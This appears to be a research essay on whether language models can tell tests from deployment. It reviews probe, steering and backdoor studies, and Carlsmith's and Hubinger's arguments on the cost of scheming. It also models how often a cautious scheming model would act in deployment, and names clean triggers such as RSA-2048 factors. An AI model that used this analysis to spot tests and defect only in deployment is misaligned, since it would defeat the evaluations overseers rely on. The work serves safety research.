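Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau probed six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Every model had at least one layer where the AUROC exceeded 0.7, although some layers scored below chance. In the two models whose training stages they could compare, the distinction was already present after the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It became clearer once the models learned to follow instructions, and changed little after that.

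They also compared the probe with what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of awareness. On individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and stated awareness stayed below 0.19, close to what random directions gave. However, pushing a model's activations towards the test side of the probe made the model mention tests more often. In three of the four models they tried, the largest increases were between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

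A successful probe shows that a layer contains information that separates two sets of prompts, but not that the model uses this information or that the information is about tests. The benchmark prompts in the 2026 study differed from the real conversations in topic, style and length as well as in context. The researchers built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts with matched style, but measured its AUROC on unmatched prompts, where a direction that partly reflected style could still score well.

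Choosing the best layer can also inflate the result. Nayan and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.860 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, but an average of 0.556 across its layers.

### When the format no longer gives the answer away

Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions and formal wording, so a model can seem to recognise tests when it has only recognised their format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used prompts that combined each context (test or deployment) with each format (benchmark or casual). Probes trained in the usual way mostly followed the format. Nayan and colleagues note that a probe can recover a real signal of context if format and context vary independently in its training data.

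A study of 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters used Devbunova's prompts. On 500 ordinary chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, 24 of the models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07, and letting a model reason before answering made no reliable difference.

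Much of this ability disappeared when format no longer indicated the context:

| Model | AUROC, ordinary transcripts | AUROC, format and context crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 0.676 | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 0.675 | 0.459 |
| Qwen3-4B without reasoning | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.644 | 0.491 |

The Gemma and Llama models correctly classified more than 90% of test prompts in benchmark format, but almost no deployment prompts in that format. A model with only one billion parameters had the highest AUROC of the 32 runs, at 0.622. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, which is further below chance (0.5) than the best score was above it, so format can hurt classification as well as help it.

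This is strong evidence about small and medium-sized open models, but weaker evidence about the leading models, because Nayan and colleagues tested none of the judges in *EvalDetectBench*. Some of those judges recognised realistic tasks with no multiple-choice format, so they probably rely on more than layout.

The smaller models' answers were also sensitive to wording. Neutral paraphrases of a set of questions significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of 36 models. In another experiment, before showing 35 models any of the transcripts, Nayan and colleagues told them that they were being tested. This statement was the same for every transcript, so it did not indicate which ones were tests, yet AUROC fell in 21 models and rose in 14.

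Rewording lowered Gemma2-9B-Instruct's accuracy on the questions from 57.5% to as little as 33.8%, while the AUROC of a probe on its activations stayed above 0.98. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the rewording disrupted the answer but left the internal distinction intact. They may be right, but they show this for only one model and 400 questions. The successful probe could also have learned particular questions. They say this is ruled out because a simpler probe stayed near chance, but a more flexible probe is also better at learning particular questions.

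### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model could recognise tests perfectly and still behave the same way in deployment. Nayan and colleagues measured behaviour separately by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the models were told the situation was real, and to 13.2% when they were told a grader would assess the response.

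Both statements made the models more cautious, perhaps because both suggested that the answer would have consequences. If the models had one policy for tests and another for deployment, the statements should have pushed them in opposite directions. The other two framings changed average compliance by only 0.1 points, although calling the situation hypothetical raised it by 30.1 points in Qwen2-7B. Across all models and framings, 21 of 140 changes were statistically significant.

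In a closer study of one DeepSeek model, calling a task hypothetical instead of real lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. A drop in refusals therefore does not necessarily mean a rise in harmful behaviour.

Nayan and colleagues also altered activations directly. Changing one layer had little effect, but changing three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its AUROC for recognising tests from 0.676 to 0.552. Random changes of the same kind did not lower it. Pushing the model towards "deployment" reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, and pushing it towards "evaluation" raised the rate by the same amount. This is the reverse of what we would expect from a model that behaves well only in tests.

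To test whether these experiments measure the same ability, the researchers compared six measures across the models. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that recognised ordinary test transcripts better were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.79 that model size did not explain. Recognition of ordinary transcripts correlated at only −0.18 with recognition when format was controlled, and at −0.11 with the strength of the internal signal.

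The other 14 correlations may include weak links that the study missed, because with about 35 models a correlation has to be stronger than roughly 0.33 to reach significance. Still, we can't predict from a high detection score how much a model's behaviour will change or how easily an intervention will change it.

Other studies differ on how much behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour. By contrast, *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites scheming experiments in which reasoning about being tested could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. The effect may well depend on the model and on what it could gain by behaving differently.

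A statement in the prompt can influence a model far more than a change to its activations. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a prompt sentence that suggested deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while pushing activations along the probe's direction recovered less than 5%. The model was following instructions rather than a hidden policy of its own, but the added sentence worked much like a context label.

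### Tests that imitate deployment

A grading notice or an implausible scenario can be strong evidence that a model is being tested, but the absence of such cues is only weak evidence of deployment, because a careful tester would leave them out. To recognise deployment with confidence, a model needs a cue that appears in real use and that testers can't reproduce.

Suppose a model receives 1,000 real requests and 1,000 tests, of which 900 contain an obvious giveaway and 100 look exactly like real requests. A model that spots every giveaway has an AUROC of 0.95, the same as the best agentic result in the study by Needham and colleagues. But when it finds no giveaway, the probability of deployment is 1,000 in 1,100, or 91%, and a more skilled model could not raise it. If testers made 500 of the tests indistinguishable from real requests, that probability would fall to 67%. A high AUROC may therefore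 reflect careless tests more than an ability to identify deployment, and testers can save their most important questions for the realistic tests.

Making a test realistic is difficult. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write seven casual versions of each test prompt with the same meaning, then chose the version that scored as most deployment-like on a probe by Nguyen and colleagues. If that probe partly follows format, as Devbunova's results suggest, the chosen version may affect the probe's score more than it affects whether the model recognises the test. A prompt can also remain suspicious, however casual its wording, if it asks for something few real users would want.

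Testers can avoid some of these problems by starting with real conversations. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025) proposed removing the last reply from such a conversation and having the model under test write a new one. The user's messages are then real, but earlier replies may still come from another model. Li and colleagues found that the original model's identity explained 11.3% of the variation in the judges' scores before any messages were replaced, and still explained 9.9% after they had replaced the last nine.

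This trace can also appear in real use, since a deployed model can take over a conversation that an older model began. It affects measurements of evaluation awareness because judges that appear to separate tests from real use may partly be responding to different writing styles.

### Models trained to switch

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to switch between two behaviours, mostly to study whether safety methods can find or remove the hidden one. They call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the cue that activates it a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the best-known example, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which a model behaves helpfully unless the instructions at the start of a conversation give a particular year. In a simpler version, the model repeats a hostile phrase whenever a message begins with a fixed string.

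Both triggers are unambiguous, but a model can respond to them without recognising deployment. Price and colleagues (2024) built an open version of the fixed-string model on Llama-2-7B. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a method for finding backdoors found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the hostile reply. The model responded to the exact string, not its meaning. It would therefore show the hidden behaviour to anyone who entered the string in a test, but not to a real user who never entered it.

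Some later experiments have changed the hidden behaviour but kept the clean trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares a model that repeats a hostile phrase with one that inserts a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer. Because both models respond to fixed strings, the comparison can show whether subtle behaviour is harder to find than blatant behaviour, but not whether a diffuse trigger is harder to find than a clean one.

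Price and colleagues used a more diffuse trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. The backdoor is meant to activate when the model reads news of something that happened after its training data ended. No fixed word marks such news, so the model has to infer from its own knowledge whether an event is in its past or its future, and the backdoor can only be as precise as that judgement.

Later work shows that the boundary is often blurred. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares three dates for the end of each model's training data: the one its developer states, the one the model gives, and one estimated from what the model knows.

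| Model | Developer's date | Model's own date | Estimate from its knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 and March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | not given | July 2024 | July 2024 |

The first three models gave dates between 9 and 19 months too early. The later of the two estimates based on their knowledge was more accurate, within three months of the developer's date. The earlier estimate suggests that their knowledge becomes sparser before it ends, perhaps because people keep writing about an event for years and the newest events have had little coverage.

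*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers which year a model treats as the present from whether the model associates a year with past or future verb forms. Across 13 models, the inferred year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.75 or 0.85 years, depending on the version of the measure.

Unfamiliar events are a further clue to deployment, but an ambiguous one, because a model could mistake an obscure past event for a new one. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of knowledge about world events, accuracy fell for events from 2023 to 2025, around the end of most models' training data, and most models refused to answer more often. One model, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often on events from before its training cutoff.

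The trigger should therefore be reliable for news from well after the cutoff but less reliable for news close to it, a problem that a fixed string doesn't have. Reading more headlines from close to the cutoff may not help, because a model that places its cutoff nine months too early will mistake events from those nine months for events after the cutoff.

Even a model that knew its exact training cutoff couldn't use it to reliably tell tests from deployment. Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended in January 2025, and Anthropic released the model that May. News from April would postdate its training data whether it appeared in a test before release or in a real conversation afterwards. Testers can also keep using recent news after release, or invent events. Many real requests mention no dated event, so a model that relied on news from after its cutoff would have no evidence in those cases that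 it was in deployment.

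## What does this imply for a model with a separate deployment policy?

Safety researchers worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue other aims later. A scheming model would have one policy for training and tests and another for deployment, so it would need to know which applies. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and trained with standard methods. He gives a probability of about 25% that a substantial part of its reason for performing well in training would be to gain power later.

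One argument for a lower probability of scheming is that scheming takes extra computation. Training favours models that perform well, and a model that uses some of its computation on a hidden plan has less left for the task. Having to infer the context from ambiguous cues might take still more computation and so make scheming less likely.

### The speed-cost argument

Carlsmith lists three kinds of extra reasoning:

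1. The model has to work out that doing well in training serves its later aims.
2. It has to check whether it has a real opportunity to escape or take over, often enough to catch one and accurately enough to avoid traps.
3. It may also work against its developers in the meantime, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then has to avoid getting caught. This is optional, because a model can simply behave well until an opportunity arises.

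He roughly estimates the first kind. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, that decision uses about 0.1% of the computation available for the task.

Scheming may also save parameters, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and training could settle on one that is simple to represent. Carlsmith estimates that this saves at most about 0.0001% of a trillion-parameter model's capacity, and concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs this saving. However, the extra reasoning is measured in computation and the saving in parameters, so the comparison depends on how training trades one against the other.

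Carlsmith calls his own calculation hazy. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it again. He also thinks both effects could be too small to matter compared with other influences on the result, such as how early the developers stop training.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, an edited transcript of a talk, Evan Hubinger makes a similar comparison but is more pessimistic. He compares models that all understand the world and their training equally well, so the deceptive one needs no extra knowledge. It does need a few more steps to get from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards. Hubinger sees those extra steps as a reason for hope, though a weak one, because he expects a strong preference for fast computation to produce worse models.

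His main evidence is a pattern called double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data can rise to a peak near the size where it only just fits the training data, then fall again. Choosing the smallest network that fits, a rough way to favour speed, would therefore pick one of the worst.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a post that grew out of conversations with Hubinger, disputes this. It argues that a moderate preference for speed needn't do much harm, and that limited budgets already create one, since doubling the computation for each training example halves the number of examples a developer can use. The post suggests giving a model few rounds of computation at first and adding more only until it performs well.

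A standard network performs the same number of operations on every input, so a hidden step inside it doesn't slow it down. The step hurts performance only if it displaces computation that the task needs. Written reasoning does slow the model down, because every extra word takes time to generate.

*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* distinguishes a limit on the most computation a model can use from a penalty on the average. Suppose an easy task takes 10 steps, an equally common hard one takes 100, and the limit is 100. A model that spends 20 extra steps on a hidden plan during the easy task stays within the limit, so the limit doesn't discourage the plan. A penalty on the average would, because the average rises from 55 steps to 65, or by 18%.

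Hubinger suggests that favouring short written reasoning might have the same effect. He expects it to help on easy inputs but thinks deception could survive on hard ones that need long reasoning anyway. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* cautions that many of these arguments lack formal proofs and may not carry over to real neural networks.

### What checking the context adds

Carlsmith's 0.1% figure covers only the decision to play along, which takes the same reasoning whatever the cues to deployment are. Inferring the context is part of the second kind of reasoning, checking for an opportunity. Carlsmith finds it less plausible that this second part is easy, at least for models only somewhat better than humans.

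With a clear enough signal, the check could take very little compute. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* describes a model that looks for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a mathematical challenge. If nobody can factor the number during training, testers can't fake this signal, and a model can verify the factors with one multiplication. The post concludes that a model with this check would still lose to an honest one on both speed and simplicity, but only "barely".

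A real example also suggests that a clean trigger depends little on the rest of the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a short Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. The signal from the phrase travels through a part of the model's activations that its ordinary processing of language identity doesn't disturb. Probes for language still classify the text as English through most of the later layers.

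Such signals may never appear. Carlsmith points out that a model waiting for an extremely obvious opportunity might first do a lot of work that helps its developers prevent a takeover. A model that relies on ordinary evidence would find more opportunities, but it would have to weigh that evidence.

How much computation a model needs to consider whether it is in a test depends mainly on where it does so. Suppose it writes 2,000 words of reasoning per request and adds 100 on this question. That is 5% more words, fifty times Carlsmith's figure. If it adds them only for the one request in 1,000 that offers something worth doing, the average increase falls to 0.005%. It would then need a first check that takes less computation to pick out those requests. If it can do all the checking within its ordinary processing, it adds no words.

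*Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* notes that deception takes more computation when developers look for it, because the model must also work to avoid detection. Memory reduces the computation needed, because the model can store a conclusion and reuse it. But Carlsmith observes that "do well in training" is easier to store than the result of a check for opportunities, which the model might have to repeat as its situation changes.

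### Why the loss on photographs doesn't carry over

Withholding the label cost a jointly trained network 29 points on CIFAR-100, but this says little about what a scheming model would lose.

The estimate is lower for a model that distinguishes testing from deployment, because it chooses between two contexts instead of ten, and because knowing that it is in deployment doesn't rule out any text it could write, whereas the CIFAR-100 label ruled out 90 of the 100 possible answers. But tests and real uses both vary widely, so the boundary between them may be harder to learn than a boundary between two kinds of photograph.

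Joint training lowers the estimate too. More than half of EWC's loss came from learning the contexts in sequence, whereas language models learn mostly from mixed data. However, a scheming model might have no training examples from deployment. Hubinger defines deployment as beginning when a model could first do something catastrophic that its developers couldn't correct in time. By that definition, every training example comes from before deployment. The model would have to recognise deployment from general knowledge, without having practised telling it apart from training.

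For the same reason, recognising real use is only part of the check. Most real conversations offer no chance to escape or take over, so a model that perfectly distinguishes tests from ordinary chats could still misjudge an opportunity to do either.

The two policies would probably choose the same action on most inputs, where I(Y;T|X) is then zero, so the average loss would be much lower. But the hidden plan depends entirely on the inputs where the policies differ, and agreement elsewhere doesn't make the model any more accurate on those inputs.

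Disguise raises the estimate, because testers can remove a cue once they discover that models rely on it, whereas nobody chose the CIFAR-100 photographs to hide their context. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute used its own coding sessions with Claude to check how realistic its tests look. Testers can improve cues in the environment, but according to the case study, some cues in the task itself may be unavoidable, because many of the risks being tested arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. Such work should become a weaker cue if developers start using models for it.

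The biggest difference is that training can't penalise most of these mistakes. During training, a schemer's best policy is to behave well, so its score doesn't suffer if it would later fail to recognise deployment. Training can penalise only the computation used to check for deployment and any false alarms, in which the model acts on its deployment policy during training. Training might therefore only weakly favour an honest model over a schemer, even if the missing label causes a large loss.

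The loss could still make scheming less attractive, because a model that could rarely tell when to act would gain less from waiting. Carlsmith's doubts about whether scheming is worthwhile are one of his main reasons for comfort. However, if developers catch a model acting in a trap and penalise the false alarm, Hubinger expects the model to become more careful about confirming that it is in deployment, because this is a smaller change than becoming honest.

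### From AUROC to missed opportunities

The AUROCs measured on language models allow a rough estimate of how often a careful model would act. Suppose the model gives each input a score for how much it resembles deployment. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution in each context, with the same spread in both, and that tests and real use are equally common. If the two means lie d standard deviations apart,

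AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.83, the best overall result in the study by Needham and colleagues, corresponds to d = 1.35. With a threshold halfway between the means, the error rate in each context is Φ(−d/2), or 25%. For 0.95, their best result on agentic transcripts, d is 2.33 and the error rate is 12%.

A scheming model would have reason to treat the two errors differently. If it misses an opportunity, it behaves well once more and can try again later, but if it acts during a test, its developers may retrain it or shut it down. Suppose a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. The model should then act only on scores that are at least ten times as likely in deployment as in a test, and the share of real deployment cases in which it acts is

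Φ(d/2 − ln(10)/d).

The table also shows what happens if a false alarm counts a hundred times as much.

| AUROC | Errors if both mistakes count equally | Acts in deployment, false alarm counts 10× | Acts in tests, false alarm counts 10× | Acts in deployment, false alarm counts 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 36% | 0.3% | 0.03% | almost 0% |
| 0.83 | 25% | 15% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.89 | 19% | 32% | 1.4% | 4% |
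| 0.95 | 12% | 57% | 1.6% | 21% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 83% | 1.0% | 60% |

The main drawback for the model is therefore that it misses opportunities to act on its deployment policy. When it misses one, it does the ordinary work its developers want, so its measured capability hardly drops.

False alarms are rare in the tenfold case, but testers can run many tests. With an AUROC of 0.83, they would catch the model about nine times in a thousand independent tests. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm in those thousand tests below 5%, the model could act in only about 0.6% of deployment cases, or 6% with an AUROC of 0.95.

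These figures are illustrative and can change a lot with the assumptions. If deployment is ten times as common as testing, this cancels the tenfold weight on false alarms, and a model with an AUROC of 0.83 would act in 75% of deployment cases and 25% of tests.

The shape of the distributions matters just as much. The earlier example, where nine in ten tests contained an obvious giveaway, also had an AUROC of 0.95. In that example, an input without a giveaway is exactly ten times as likely in deployment as in a test. The model would therefore act in every deployment case if a false alarm counted slightly less than ten times as much as a miss, and would never act if it counted slightly more. With the normal distributions, it acted in 57% of deployment cases.

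The calculation also treats each case as a single decision. Over a long job, independent clues would make the model act more often, though clues with a shared cause would soon stop helping. The published AUROCs are probably an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, so the model may act less often than calculated.

### Is the added cost close to zero?

Some of the people most concerned about scheming expect it to be easy. One reason to agree is that a model already represents its situation for ordinary purposes. For example, recognising a multiple-choice test helps it answer in the right format. If honest and deceptive models have the same knowledge of the world, as Hubinger assumes, the deceptive one only has to use existing information for another purpose.

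The probes of Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau partly support this, since the best layer in every model had an AUROC above 0.7. With an AUROC of 0.7, a cautious policy would act in only 0.3% of deployment cases, though a model can combine information from several layers.

Training doesn't seem to remove reasoning about tests either. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that stated awareness of tests rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that metagaming, or reasoning about the test and its grader, became more common across successive versions of OpenAI's o3. We might expect training to reduce this reasoning if it were a significant burden, but working out what a grader rewards can raise a model's score, and that benefit may have outweighed the burden. A check that serves only a hidden plan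 wouldn't have this benefit.

Carlsmith makes the main argument that the cost persists. He compares a scheming model to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state, where the police keep staging false opportunities and control much of what the plotter can learn. A model that is too cautious gives its developers time to make it safe, while one that spends too much effort on checking does worse at its task, which training penalises.

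Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes models more likely to treat ambiguous cues as signs of a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) compares versions of three models with and without extended reasoning. Each version received 240 prompts, half in the style of research tests and half in an ordinary style, along with a statement that it was helping a real user. The reasoning versions showed evaluation awareness 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often. They identified cues such as an unusually structured specification, which the other versions treated as plausible in real work.

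However, a model that suspects a test more often doesn't necessarily distinguish tests from real use more accurately. Nayan and colleagues found that reasoning made no reliable difference to AUROC in smaller open models. The versions in the newer comparison also differ in their training, so the reasoning written before answering may not explain the whole gap.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing clean and diffuse cues in one model. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models, called X100, that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they recognise a test. At first, the trained model reasoned at length about whether it was in a test and whether to add the symbol. They then trained it further on examples from which another model had removed this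 reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of the time that the final model added the symbol. The instructions always identified the model as an X100 model. In the last three columns, they also included a statement about the context.

| Prompts | No statement | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 0.1 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 0.9 |
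| IFEval (following instructions) | 2.8 | 51.4 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat (real chats) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 7.6 | 0.2 |

On MMLU, the format alone was enough for the model to add the symbol, and telling it that it was in an evaluation made almost no difference. On HarmBench, the same statement raised the rate at which it added the symbol by 89 points. Without the statement, the model added the symbol to real chats from WildChat more often than to HarmBench's test requests, so its own inference would have ranked the two sets in the wrong order, although WildChat may contain some test-like prompts. For the second stage of training, Donnelly and colleagues kept only test examples on which the model already produced the symbol, which may have taught it to rely on conspicuous formats.

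The explicit statement worked even when it was false, with a rate of 62.1% for real chats. In two sets of agentic tests, however, the rate never rose above 6.3%, even when the model was told about the evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those tasks and the training examples.

The MMLU result shows that a model can recognise an obvious test without writing out any reasoning about it. Donnelly and colleagues also report that the trained model scored slightly lower than the original on capability benchmarks and produced much shorter outputs. Neither change measures the cost of the check, because the training altered many things at once and deliberately removed reasoning. Adding a symbol is also far easier than carrying out a second policy.

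Their experiments with activations give each side some support. They shifted the trained model's activations along a direction that separates test prompts from deployment prompts in the original model. On HarmBench, shifting them one way raised the rate of the symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%, and shifting them the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. The new behaviour therefore seems to draw on something the original model already represented. But just before the model began to reason, the same direction predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of only 0.485 over four sets of prompts, and the best of ten probes reached 0.661. The model's decision evidently depends on more than any of these probes captured.

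Models can also get better at recognizing tests while reasoning about them less often in writing. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of test contexts, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

The added computation is probably close to zero when cues are conspicuous. When they are ambiguous, the clearest measured effect is on reliability, since models often miss the test or detect one where there is none. Computation could still increase if a model had to reason longer to reach the same reliability, but none of these experiments compares the amount of reasoning at a fixed level of reliability.

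Earlier work with deliberately trained models is of limited help, because it often measured the planted behaviour but not what else changed. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that such a model should stay about as capable as the one it came from. Its survey of earlier projects found that one on hidden objectives reported how often the target behaviour occurred, but not whether the model kept its general chat ability. Another project, on training with invented documents, reported only partly on whether that ability was kept.
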